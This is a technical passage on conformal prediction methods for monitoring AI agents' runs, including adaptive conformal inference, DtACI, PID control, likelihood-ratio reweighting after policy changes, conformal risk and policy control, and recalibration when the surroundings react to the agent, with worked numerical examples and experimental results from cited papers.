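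By this measure, an uninformative rule that repeatedly issues the set of all runs nine times and then the empty set once is better than adaptive conformal inference. The rule has exactly 5 misses after 50 runs and 100 after 1,000. Against the agent that leaves the envelope whenever it can, adaptive conformal inference also issues the set of all runs nine times out of ten.

In a later paper, Gibbs and Candès themselves repeat a related criticism by Bastani and colleagues, that the rule may reach the right average only by correcting its past mistakes. The level could swing between much too high and much too low and still satisfy the bound because the errors cancel, so a useful method has to do more than satisfy it.

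Some operators can't tolerate even a small surplus of misses, for instance because investigators examine every miss and have time for only one run in ten. Liu studies a strict quota, under which the number of misses after t runs may never exceed αt. An operator can enforce it on any sequence by issuing the set of all possible runs whenever another miss would break the quota. At α = 0.10, the operator has to do this for each of the first nine runs.

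Liu shows that meeting the quota requires wider intervals even when runs are independent and the operator knows their distribution exactly. Under regularity conditions, the total extra width over T runs grows at least in proportion to log T. In an experiment on California housing data, adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 exceeded the quota in every trial, by as many as 12 misses. Adding the safeguard removed all the violations with a modest increase in average interval length, 2.9% with one predictor and 4.1% with another.

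### Choosing the step size

A large step adjusts the level quickly after a change but also keeps moving it when nothing has changed. The table shows this for α = 0.10. It assumes that runs are independent, that thresholds are exact for each level before the change, and that the change raises the probability of a miss by the same amount at every level.

| Step size γ | Usual fluctuation in coverage without drift | Runs needed to correct half of a sudden change | Largest surplus of misses since the start |
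|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 5 percentage points | 14 | 2.9 |
| 0.01 | about 2 points | 69 | 10.9 |
| 0.005 | about 1.5 points | 138 | 20.9 |

Gibbs and Candès bound the squared error in coverage at a single step, in a model where the environment switches between states at random. The bound is smallest when γ is proportional to the square root of the distance the ideal level moves per step. This supports using a larger γ when drift is faster, but the operator doesn't know that distance.

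They used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. One experiment predicted the daily volatility of stock prices, with a target coverage of 90%. Over rolling periods of 500 trading days, the adaptive method's coverage varied no more than it would if each day independently had a 90% chance of being covered. With a fixed level, coverage fell well below 90% in some periods, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They plotted only the four stocks, out of 12, on which the fixed level clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all 12.

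The theorem's bound, about 0.36 over 500 days, is too loose to explain this success. Coverage also depends heavily on the choice of score. When Gibbs and Candès stopped dividing each error by the predicted volatility, coverage swung much further from 90%, because the distribution of the scores now changed with the market. A score that already adjusts for task size leaves less for the online rule to correct.

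Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, removed the need to choose one step size. Their method, DtACI (dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference), works as follows:

1. Run several copies of the rule in parallel, each with its own step size and its own level.
2. After each run, compute how badly each copy's level fitted the outcome, and reduce the weight of the copies that fitted badly.
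3. Spread a small share of the total weight evenly over all copies, so that a step size that is useless now can recover quickly later.
4. For the next envelope, pick one copy's level at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

The pinball loss measures fit. Let βₜ be the highest level at which the envelope would still have contained run t. The loss is α(βₜ − αₜ) for a hit and (1−α)(αₜ − βₜ) for a miss. At α = 0.10, if αₜ and βₜ differ by 0.08, the loss is 0.008 for a hit and 0.072 for a miss. The original rule is gradient descent on this loss.

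Regret is a rule's total loss minus that of the best fixed level in hindsight. Long-run coverage doesn't penalize the rule that alternates between covering everything and covering nothing, but regret does. If runs don't drift and the thresholds are exact, that rule has an average loss of 0.09 per run, compared with 0.045 for a constant level of 0.10, so its regret grows without limit. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) proves that when this loss is applied to interval widths and the data come from one fixed distribution that meets certain conditions, any algorithm with small regret also approaches the best fixed width.

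DtACI has small regret over every period of a given length, not only over the whole record. AgACI, an earlier method by Zaffran and colleagues, also combines several step sizes but weights old and recent performance similarly. AgACI can settle on one good step size under steady drift, but it may be slow to switch to a larger one when an abrupt change follows a long calm period.

Strongly adaptive methods are designed to keep regret small over periods of all lengths at once, so the operator doesn't have to guess how long each phase of the agent's behavior will last. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes the best-known one, SAOCP, by Bhatnagar and colleagues. SAOCP combines many copies of an online gradient method that sets its own step sizes. The copies start at different times, so some learn only from recent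 runs.

Decaying steps suit an agent whose behavior settles down. With a constant step, the level keeps fluctuating. If the step shrinks as runs accumulate, the level can converge, but later corrections become slow. If the step is 0.05 divided by the square root of the number of runs so far, then after 1,000 runs, correcting half of a sudden change takes nearly 500 more runs, compared with 14 at a constant 0.05. Operators should therefore reset decaying steps after any known change.

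### Controlling the threshold directly

Anastasios Angelopoulos, Emmanuel Candès and Ryan Tibshirani introduced conformal PID control in 2023. It adjusts the score threshold itself instead of the level. Engineers use PID controllers to hold a quantity such as temperature at a target, and the letters stand for three kinds of correction:

- The proportional part raises the threshold by η(1−α) after a miss and lowers it by ηα after a hit, where η is a step size in units of the score. With α = 0.10 and η = 0.1, a threshold of 2.4 becomes 2.49 after a miss or 2.39 after a hit.
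- The integral part adds a correction that grows with the accumulated surplus of misses.
- The derivative part adds a forecast of the next score, which helps if scores follow a predictable pattern, such as rising every Monday.

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof of a bound for the proportional part. If all scores lie between 0 and B, the share of misses over any W consecutive runs, whenever they begin, exceeds α by at most (B + η)/(ηW). With B = 10 and η = 0.1, the bound is about 0.10 for 1,000 runs, but for 100 runs it is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

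The proof depends on a known limit B, which doesn't exist for an agent that can spend without limit. A robot has a different problem, since it can't plan a path around an obstacle that might be anywhere. Huang and colleagues replace the limit with a condition on the agent. If the threshold stays high for long enough, the agent must act so that the miss rate stays below α. A robot might do this by slowing down, which makes its surroundings easier to predict.

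One test used a simulated highway with 50 other cars. The controlled car had a fast policy and a cautious one, both trained at speeds of 20 to 30 meters per second. It switched to the cautious policy when the predicted closeness of other cars plus the conformal threshold passed a limit. In tests at up to 40 meters per second, each drive ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. Switching raised the average drive time from 19.4 seconds with the fast policy alone to 37.8 seconds, and lowered the average speed from 35.1 to 23.9 meters per second. Part of the gain comes from driving slowly, but at equal collision rates, switching with the conformal threshold allowed higher speeds than switching with several other measures of uncertainty.

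### Updating after each step or after each run

The guarantee applies to whatever unit the operator updates on. If the operator updates after every step of a 20-step run, the rule controls only the share of steps that fall outside their limits. At α = 0.10, whole-run coverage can then be anywhere from zero to 90%.

Updating once per run, with the run's largest scaled error as the score, controls the share of runs that leave the envelope. However, the envelope adapts more slowly, because 50 runs provide 50 updates instead of 1,000, and it can't respond to a change within a run.

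An operator can also get whole-run coverage from per-step updates by dividing α by the number of steps, as in a Bonferroni correction. With α = 0.005 per step, the long-run average is about one missed step per ten runs, so at most about one run in ten contains a miss. But the step size then has to be much smaller. At γ = 0.05, a miss takes the level from 0.005 to about −0.045, and each hit restores only 0.00025, so the envelope would contain everything for 180 steps, or nine runs.

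If complete runs are exchangeable, an operator who uses the adaptive bands of Zhou and colleagues doesn't have to make this choice. If behavior drifts between runs, the operator can adjust the bands' final calibration over complete runs with a second online rule, updated once per run.

### An adaptive planner for a drone

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) used per-step updates to steer a simulated drone away from a flying frisbee. Their planner needs no calibration runs because it learns its prediction errors during the flight. It forecasts the frisbee's position up to ten steps out and keeps a separate level for each number of steps ahead. The planner can't check a six-step forecast until six steps later, so it updates the six-step level with the forecast it made six steps ago.

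The guarantee covers only the one-step forecasts. For these, the average probability of safety over T steps is at least 1 − α − (α₁ + γ)/(γT), provided that the planner finds a feasible plan at every step. With γ = 0.05 and α₁ = α = 0.10, the average over 50 steps is at most 0.06 below the target of 0.90. The guarantee doesn't bound the probability of a collision during a whole flight.

Dixit and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations at each of two permitted failure rates, 2.5% and 5%. They compared their planner with one that estimates uncertainty by resampling past errors and another that uses a Kalman filter, which assumes Gaussian errors. Each cell gives the results for the two rates in that order.

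| Planner | Found feasible plans | Avoided the frisbee, if plans were feasible | Average smallest distance to the frisbee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal | 83.8%, 80.9% | 99.2%, 100% | 2.91, 2.74 |
| Resampling | 87.4%, 90.3% | 100%, 100% | 14.2, 4.97 |
| Kalman filter | 97.1%, 97.6% | 100%, 100% | 5.27, 4.25 |

The adaptive planner kept less distance than the others, which Dixit and colleagues present as its advantage because the others were more cautious than necessary. But it was also the most likely to find no feasible plan. If those cases count as failures, it succeeded in about 83% of simulations at the stricter setting, compared with 97% for the Kalman filter. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to the regions suddenly changing size when the step size is too large, even though they used the version that tunes the step size.

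The theorem doesn't apply to the simulations where the planner found no feasible plan. Dixit and colleagues also kept the level between 0 and 1, which removes the guarantee for arbitrary sequences. The experiment is best read as an early demonstration that a robot can calibrate during a single flight, not as evidence that the adaptive planner is safer than the alternatives.

### Detecting drift and discarding old runs

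An online rule adjusts the envelope after each hit or miss, without using how far the run was from the edge. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) uses the scores to detect drift. Its algorithm, DriftOCP, applies split conformal prediction to a set of past runs and updates that set when a test detects a change in the distribution of scores. The operator doesn't have to know when or how often changes occur.

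Methods can be judged by their training-conditional regret. This is the expected sum, over all runs, of the absolute difference between the target coverage, 1−α, and the probability that the envelope contains the run given all past data. Because the differences are absolute, errors in opposite directions can't cancel, so a small regret means that coverage is close to the target at most individual runs.

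The rule that alternates between covering everything and covering nothing has a regret of 180 after 1,000 runs, because its coverage is 0.10 too high on nine runs out of ten and 0.90 too low on the tenth. If nothing drifts, calibrating on all past runs gives a regret of about 15, all of it from sampling error. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.05 would have a regret of nearly 40 even with exact thresholds for every level, because its level keeps changing.

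DriftOCP's regret is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest that any method can guarantee, for both abrupt changes and gradual drift. This version requires the operator to fit the scores on separate data. A second version lets the predictor learn from the same runs, provided that its predictions don't depend too strongly on any single run.

For their regret guarantee, Liang, Ren and Chen assume that the runs are independent. An agent violates this assumption if it keeps a memory, changes its own later tasks or reacts to the envelope. The regret guarantee then no longer holds, but the weaker average guarantee of adaptive conformal inference still does. An operator could use DriftOCP's thresholds and keep a running level on top of them as a safeguard.

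### The price of arbitrary sequences in width

None of these average guarantees limits the size of the envelope when the sequence is arbitrary. Srinivas proves that limiting the size requires allowing extra misses. The outcomes are numbers between 0 and 1, and the benchmark is the shortest single interval that would have covered a share 1−α of them. An algorithm may use intervals up to μ times as long as this benchmark. Since the benchmark could be arbitrarily short, the algorithm only has to compete with intervals of at least some minimum width.

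Even modest coverage can require wide intervals. For example, an operator wants to cover half of all runs of an agent whose runs can cost up to $100. In the first half of the record, the cost is spread evenly between $0 and $1. In the second half, it is spread either between $0 and $100 or between $0 and $0.01. An interval $1 wide would have been enough if the later costs ranged up to $100, and one $0.01 wide if they ranged only up to $0.01.

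During the first half, the operator can't tell which of the two cases applies. Covering many runs in that half requires intervals far longer than $0.01. Waiting until the second half doesn't help because, if costs spread up to $100, covering many of those runs requires intervals far longer than $1. In one of the two cases, the average interval length is at least 12.5 times the benchmark.

Srinivas's algorithm accepts more misses to avoid such lengths. For a record of T runs, it works as follows:

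1. Keep the current interval as long as it would have missed at most αT of all past outcomes.
2. When it exceeds this number, find the shortest interval that would have missed at most αT of them.
3. Stretch that interval by the factor μ around its center, or further if it would otherwise be shorter than μ times the minimum width, and use it from then on.

For μ above 3, the intervals are never longer than μ times the benchmark or μ times the minimum width, whichever is larger. Most replacements make the interval much longer, so there can be only a few of them, and the interval can't miss much more than αT outcomes between two replacements. The total number of misses is therefore at most of order

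[log(1/minimum width) / log μ] × (αT + 1).

With a minimum width of 0.001 and μ = 10, the ratio of logarithms is 3. The constants in the proof raise the limit to about 8αT misses. This is 8% of runs at α = 0.01, which may be acceptable, but 80% at α = 0.10, which makes the guarantee almost useless. Allowing μ = 100 only lowers the ratio to 1.5.

No algorithm can do much better. Srinivas constructs sequences on which any method with the same limit on set length must make a number of misses of this order, even if it uses randomness or sets that aren't intervals. So a method whose coverage approaches 1−α on every sequence, as adaptive conformal inference does, must sometimes use sets many times longer than the benchmark.

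Exchangeable data are far easier. There, an algorithm can match the benchmark's length, with μ = 1, and its coverage falls short of 1−α only by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√T. But an operator can't have both guarantees. For α below 1/4, Srinivas proves that any algorithm with a limit on average width for all sequences must, on some sequence of independent draws from one distribution, make a number of misses of order

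min{log(1/minimum width) / log μ, log(1/α)} × αT.

In most online learning problems, a single algorithm can be nearly optimal for both ordinary and arbitrary data. But here, an operator who wants small envelopes has to decide in advance how much to sacrifice in ordinary periods for protection against arbitrary ones.

The benchmark can be the wrong goal for monitoring an agent. Suppose 90% of runs are routine, with costs spread evenly between $0 and $1, and the other 10% are large jobs, with costs spread evenly between $0 and $100. A single interval about $1 wide covers 90% of all runs. Covering 90% of each kind takes an interval $0.90 wide for routine runs and one $90 wide for large jobs, for an average width of $9.81. By Srinivas's measure, the separate intervals are almost ten times too long, but the single interval misses nearly every large job.

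## Reweighting old runs when the agent's policy changes

An online rule corrects the envelope only after runs have started to fall outside it. When a developer changes the agent on purpose, the operator can often correct the envelope in advance, because the developer knows how the agent's choices have changed. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If the operator knows both the old and new policies, and the environment responds to each action as before, the operator can reweight old runs and use them in place of new ones. The envelope then has the stated coverage from the first new run.

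### The weighted threshold

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues derived the weights in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same. For an agent, the input is the action and the outcome is what happens next.

Let p(z) be the probability density of a run z under the old policy and p′(z) its density under the new one. The likelihood ratio is w(z) = p′(z)/p(z). Now imagine the n calibration runs and the new run in a shuffled pile, z₁ to zₙ₊₁. If zᵢ is the new run, the joint density is p′(zᵢ) times p(zⱼ) for all the others, which equals w(zᵢ) times the product of p(zⱼ) over the whole pile. That product is the same for every i, so

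P(the new run is zᵢ) = w(zᵢ) / [w(z₁) + … + w(zₙ₊₁)].

If the policy hasn't changed, every run has probability 1/(n+1), as in the usual rank argument. If it has, the runs' probabilities replace the fixed recency weights in the weighted threshold. The calibration runs with scores at or below the threshold must still hold at least a share 1−α of the total weight, which includes the new run's. Weighting by exact likelihood ratios loses no coverage, whereas recency weights, which the operator picks by judgment, may lose some.

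Suppose the maintenance agent starts each run by choosing to patch a module or rewrite it. The old policy rewrote in 20% of runs and the new one does so in 40%, so the ratio is 2 for a rewrite and 0.75 for a patch. The 199 calibration runs include 40 rewrites, which have the highest scores, and 159 patches. Their weights add up to 199.25. If the new run is a rewrite, the total is 201.25, and the runs up to the threshold must weigh at least 90% of that, or 181.1. The nine highest-scoring runs weigh 18 and the rest weigh 181.25, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score. The threshold is the same if the new run is a patch. Without weights, the operator would use the 180th smallest score. About half of all rewrites score above that, so coverage would fall to about 80%.

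Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test points so that two of the five inputs followed a different distribution, and averaged over 5,000 random splits. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted points, and the weighted version covered 90.8%. When they instead estimated the ratios by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, average coverage was 91.0%. When the agent's own policy changes, the developer usually doesn't need to estimate the ratios, because the probabilities can be computed.

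Coverage varied more between splits with weights than without them, because unequal weights lower the effective sample size. The usual formula for it is

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

After reweighting, the 199 runs in the example have an effective sample size of about 159. Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted data, with the number of calibration points cut to the effective sample size in their own experiment, and its coverage varied almost as much as the weighted method's.

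### Whole runs and the horizon problem

The probability of a whole run is a product of the probabilities of the starting situation, of each action and of each response from the environment. Only the action probabilities differ between the policies, so everything else cancels in the ratio:

w(run) = product over all steps of [new probability of the action / old probability of the action].

The operator therefore doesn't need a model of the environment, but must log every action along with the situation in which the agent took it.

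Small changes compound in this product, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 50 steps multiplies to about 117. If 1,000 calibration runs have ratios that average 1, a new run with a ratio of 117 carries 10.5% of the total weight. This share exceeds α = 0.10, so the run's threshold is infinite and the envelope includes the run no matter how unusual it is.

The effective sample size shrinks at a similar pace. Ratios average 1 under the old policy, so the effective sample size of n runs is roughly n divided by the average squared ratio. In *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of such ratios across the sciences, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) show that this average grows exponentially with the number of steps when the steps' ratios are independent and have the same distribution. The same calculation works for dependent steps if each step's squared ratio averages 1.05 given the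 past. An agent that used to choose evenly between two actions at every step, and now picks one of them 61% of the time, has an average squared ratio of about 1.05 per step.

| Steps per run | Average squared ratio of a run | What 1,000 runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 614 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 377 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 87 |
| 100 | 131.5 | 8 |

The effective sample size that an operator computes from the logs can be too high. Runs with very large ratios are rare under the old policy, so the logs may contain none of them, and the weights look more even than they should.

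The ratio doesn't exist for an action that the old policy never took, such as a call to a newly installed tool. Chen and colleagues warn that no amount of old data can fill this gap. But the old logs can still represent runs that don't include such an action. If the new agent calls the new tool in 1% of its runs, the operator can build a weighted 90% envelope for the other 99%, and overall coverage is then at least 0.99 × 0.90, or 89.1%. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that a gap at a single step makes the two distributions of runs mutually singular, meaning that they have no runs in common.

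### Off-policy prediction

Off-policy prediction uses an old policy's data to predict what a new policy will do. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, select old runs instead of weighting them all. They predict the return, which is the total reward of a run.

Zhang and colleagues draw an action for each old run from an auxiliary policy, whose probabilities are proportional to the ratio of the new policy to the old, and keep the run if its action matches the drawn one. In the example, this keeps 27% of the patches and 73% of the rewrites, so rewrites make up 40% of the selected runs, as they do under the new policy. Drawing from the new policy itself would keep 60% of the patches and 40% of the rewrites, so rewrites would make up only 14% of the selected runs. A further weight corrects for starting situations that the selection over-represents. If the operator knows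 the old policy, coverage is at least 1−α in finite samples.

This selection keeps about 36% of the runs. With ten such choices per run, it would keep about one run in 25,000. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that weights all the runs, which helps somewhat. However, they tested at most five decision stages and leave long runs as an open problem.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) covers returns that accumulate without end. Its method resamples k-step segments according to their weights and uses a learned model of returns, so the weights don't have to span an entire run. The result depends on how well the model and the weights fit. A return also describes much less than a behavior envelope does, because two runs can earn the same reward in very different ways.

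Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, construct envelopes for the paths of several agents over every step. Some of the agents switch to a known new policy, while the others keep their old ones. The others may still move differently because they meet different situations, but their action probabilities in any given situation haven't changed. Those probabilities therefore cancel in the ratio used to reweight old runs, leaving only the policies of the agents that switched. If the other agents also revise their policies in response, their probabilities no longer cancel and the operator has to recalibrate.

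The threshold depends on the new run's ratio, which is unknown in advance, so computing the exact envelope would require checking every possible run. Kuipers and colleagues instead compute one threshold from the largest ratio of any run in the exact envelope. A larger ratio for the new run can only raise the threshold, so the resulting envelope contains the exact one. But they have to search for that largest ratio by simulating runs, and if the search misses it, the envelope may be too small.

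In the first test, three simulated agents moved in a plane, and one of them acquired a bias toward moving down. The target was 95% coverage of paths up to 12 steps long. Ordinary conformal prediction lost up to 20 percentage points of coverage. The weighted method stayed on target until the bias reached a probability of 0.2, then fell short by much less than ordinary conformal prediction did. Its prediction region was unbounded for up to 6.6% of the test cases.

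The second test predicted four steps of a race between three simulated cars. When the controlled car's share of random actions rose from 20% to 70%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 93.0% of the paths, and the weighted method covered 95.5% with a threshold about 10% larger. Here the search for the largest ratio used the true simulator, which an operator wouldn't have. Kuipers and colleagues left out results for larger shifts, where the guarantee can become trivial.

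### When past runs shape the new policy

These weights assume that the developer chose the new policy without using the calibration runs, but developers often retrain an agent on its own logs. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022), Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues study a similar problem, in which an engineer trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to propose a better protein. The relation between a protein's sequence and its quality stays the same, but the engineer's data determine which sequence comes next. They call this feedback covariate shift.

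If an old run zᵢ in the shuffled pile had been the new one, the developer would have trained on the other n runs, including the actual new one, and obtained a slightly different policy. The numerator of zᵢ's ratio must therefore come from that policy. This generally requires training n+1 models for every possible outcome of the new run, but for some simple models, such as ridge regression, n+1 models in total are enough.

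Splitting the data avoids the retraining. If the developer trains on one batch of logs and the operator calibrates on another, the new policy does not depend on the calibration runs, so ordinary likelihood ratios are correct. Fannjiang and colleagues note that the two sets of weights are close when swapping one data point barely changes the trained policy.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extend the method to many rounds, in which each new input depends on everything observed so far. Their theorem covers any joint density f of the n+1 runs. The weight of zᵢ is

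(sum of f over all orderings that end with zᵢ) / (sum of f over all orderings).

A conformal envelope with these weights has coverage of at least 1−α. "Any distribution" means that a valid set of weights exists for each f. A single envelope that worked for every f would contradict the impossibility result for arbitrary data. The operator has to know f, or at least the part of it that depends on the order of the runs.

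Validity also doesn't limit the envelope's size. For example, if each run in the log records its position in the sequence, the runs have only one possible order. The new run then gets all the weight, so the threshold is infinite and the envelope contains everything.

The number of orderings is (n+1)!, which is about 40 million for 10 calibration runs and about 8 × 10³⁷⁴ for 199. Exchangeability removes the problem by making all orderings equally probable. When an agent chooses its own inputs, f is the product of the agent's choice probabilities, which the developer knows, and the probabilities of the environment's responses, which are the same in every ordering and cancel. With 32 independent initial points, the fifth round still requires about 52 million terms. Prinster and colleagues keep only the factors from the last few rounds. Keeping the last two rounds reduces the number of terms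 to 1,332, but the guarantee is no longer exact.

In simulated protein design with 32 initial points, keeping two rounds maintained the target coverage over five rounds, while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round method both fell short. With a neural network as the predictor, keeping three or four rounds maintained coverage over ten rounds, but some intervals were infinitely wide. In active learning, where a model requests the data it is least certain about, keeping three rounds maintained coverage over 70 requests, while adaptive conformal inference lost coverage. Prinster and colleagues also found they could keep the intervals finite by limiting how far the agent's choices shifted.

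### Choosing a policy by its predicted behavior

A developer who can limit how far the policy shifts can also choose the new policy, for example by deploying the boldest candidate that still looks safe. A guarantee for a fixed policy doesn't carry over to one chosen this way. Suppose 20 candidate policies each cause harm in 6% of runs, the developer tolerates 5%, and each candidate is tested on 200 separate runs. Any one candidate has about a one in three chance of showing a harm rate of 5% or less by luck, but at least one of the 20 almost certainly will.

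Conformal risk control makes the choice part of the calibration. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) replaces the probability of a miss with the average of any loss between 0 and a maximum B. A setting λ controls the loss, and a larger λ never increases it. The rule selects the smallest λ for which

[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B] / (n+1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration run i. The expected loss on the next run is then at most α. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

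For example, λ could be a spending limit and the loss a run's spending above that limit, capped at $20. If the operator accepts an average loss of $0.50 and has 199 calibration runs, the sum in brackets can be at most $100. The rule therefore picks the lowest limit for which the calibration runs' losses total no more than $80.

The proof compares this λ with the one the operator would pick if the new run's loss were known. By exchangeability, the expected loss at that ideal setting is at most α. Using B in place of the unknown loss can only make λ larger, and a larger λ can't increase the loss.

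The last step fails if the loss can rise as λ grows. The share of alarms that are false can rise this way, because a higher limit removes true alarms as well as false ones. *Conformal Risk Control* includes an example in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. One remedy replaces each run's loss at λ with its largest loss at λ or any higher setting. This restores the guarantee but can be very conservative. If one run has a loss of 1 only at a low setting and another only at a higher one, their average loss never exceeds 0.5, but the modified average at the low setting is 1.

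Modifying the average loss instead of each individual loss avoids this excess. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) explains that the original guarantee for this version was only asymptotic. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two parts. The first shows that a loss that never rises keeps the selected setting stable when the data change slightly, and the second shows that this stability is enough to control the risk. Other stable rules can therefore have finite-sample guarantees too.

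### Capping the change from a safe policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, apply this idea to the policy itself. The developer has a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is known to be at most α, and an optimized policy π₁, which may not be safe. The deployed policy lies between them:

π_β(action) is proportional to min[π₁(action), β π₀(action)].

The cap β limits how much more often the agent can take an action than the safe policy would. A very small cap gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimized policy. The method chooses β from runs of the safe policy:

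1. Start with the smallest cap in a list.
2. Weight each safe run by its likelihood ratio under π_β, and give the unknown next run the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss, B.
3. If the weighted average loss is at most α, move to the next larger cap. Otherwise, stop and use the last cap that passed.

Suppose an agent decides once per run whether to delete old files. The safe policy deletes them in 2% of runs and the optimized policy in 30%. The developer tolerates harm in up to 5% of runs. In 1,000 runs of the safe policy, the agent deleted files 20 times, and 10 of those deletions did harm.

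| Cap β | Runs in which the agent deletes files | Weighted estimate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| 3.5 | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| 15 | 30.0% | 16.3% |

With these caps, the method selects 3.5. If deletions do harm exactly half the time, the true rate of harm is 4.5%. Deletions actually increase by a factor of 4.5 rather than 3.5 because the probabilities must add up to 1 again after capping.

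The agent can sample from π_β by rejection. It draws an action from the optimized policy and accepts it with probability min(1, β π₀/π₁). Here it accepts 23% of proposed deletions and all other proposals, so it needs about 1.3 draws per decision. For small caps, drawing from the safe policy is more efficient. A developer who changes the tolerance only has to select a new cap, without retraining either policy.

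The guarantee isn't exactly α. The expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures the relative change in the selected cap when one calibration run replaces another. This term can be large when harm is rare. If the caps in the example form a continuous range, replacing one harmful run with a harmless one moves the selected cap from about 3.5 to 3.9, or by 11%. With an ε of that size, the theorem limits harm only to about 16%. With ten times as many runs, the same replacement moves the cap by about 1%, and the limit is close to 6%.

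The theorem also assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same, that the developer can compute both policies' probabilities, and that each policy can take every action the other can. Mixing a little of the safe policy into the optimized one helps meet the last condition. With several rounds of retraining, the exact weights again involve all orderings. Prinster and colleagues approximate them by treating all past policies as one mixture, so their experiments test an approximation of the theorem's method.

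One experiment searched for sequences of 32 symbols that scored well on an artificial test function modeled on protein design. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed the sequences, and each infeasible sequence had a loss of 1. Without a cap, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. The cap kept this share under control, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no cap, probably because the search wasted fewer evaluations. A tolerance of 60% suits a search in which failures do little harm, so this result doesn't show that a cap would improve performance at the much lower tolerances that dangerous actions require.

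In active learning on three datasets, the method kept constraint violations at the target of 20%, and the resulting model was sometimes more accurate than without the cap. A third experiment used medical answers from the older model GPT-3.5-Turbo to test a related rule for losses that can rise and fall. The rule removed doubtful claims and kept the share of false claims among the rest at or below every target. It retained at least as many true claims as the two alternatives, and often many more.

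The cap controls only the average of one loss, so the operator still has to predict the capped agent's runs to get a behavior envelope. This prediction should use separate runs of the safe policy, since the first batch determined the cap. The cap makes the prediction easier. If no run is more than M times as probable under the capped policy as under the safe one, the average squared ratio is at most M, so n safe runs are worth at least about n/M runs of the capped policy. In the example, M is 4.5, so 1,000 safe runs are worth at least 220 capped runs, and the actual figure is about 800.

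This bound requires a cap on whole runs, since caps on single steps multiply over the run. To keep the ratio of a 50-step run below 4.5 with equal caps at each step, no action could become more than about 3% more probable. Rejection sampling can enforce a cap on whole runs directly, but only if the agent can discard a finished run, as it can with a draft or in a test copy of the system, but not after it has spent money.

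## Recalibrating when the surroundings react to the agent

Likelihood ratios correct for a change in the agent's own policy, but only if other agents respond to each action as before. In a reactive environment, other agents change their behavior in response to the policy, and old runs don't show what they will do next. Adaptive conformal inference maintains its long-run average coverage even then, but this doesn't guarantee coverage in the first runs after an update.

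Suppose a car plans its route to stay outside a conformal radius around a pedestrian's forecast path. A new radius changes the route, and the pedestrian reacts to the new route. This changes the forecast error, so the radius no longer has its stated coverage. Recalibrating on new runs gives another radius, which changes the route again.

Suppose that when the car uses a radius of r meters, 90% of pedestrians stay within 1.2 − 0.5r meters of the forecast, because a car that keeps its distance disturbs them less. If the car starts with no radius, it needs 1.20 m. When it uses 1.20 m, 0.60 m would be enough. When it uses 0.60 m, it needs 0.90 m, so its coverage is too low. Further rounds give 0.75 m and 0.83 m, and the radius settles at 0.80 m. This is an equilibrium because recalibrating on the data it produces leaves it unchanged.

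### Repeated recalibration

Binny and Dixit turn this process into an algorithm for a robot that moves among other robots:

1. Start with no safety margin.
2. Run the robot with the current margin and record a new batch of runs.
3. Compute the conformal threshold from that batch alone.
4. Move the margin most of the way to the new threshold, by a share γ of the difference.
5. Repeat until the margin and the new threshold nearly agree.

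Their convergence proof treats one round as two maps, one from the distribution of runs to a threshold and one from the threshold to the distribution of runs it causes. They assume each map has a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much its output can change per unit of change in its input. They measure the distance between distributions with the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. If the constants are L₁ and L₂, one round multiplies the distance between any two starting distributions by at most L₁L₂. When this product is below 1, the round is a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem repeated rounds converge to the same equilibrium from any starting distribution.

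At the equilibrium, the calibration runs and the next run come from the same distribution, so the usual guarantee applies. Cherenson and Panagou (2026) point out in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* that the proof establishes convergence but not coverage after each update. The proof also assumes an exact threshold in every round, whereas the experiments used 250 calibration runs per round.

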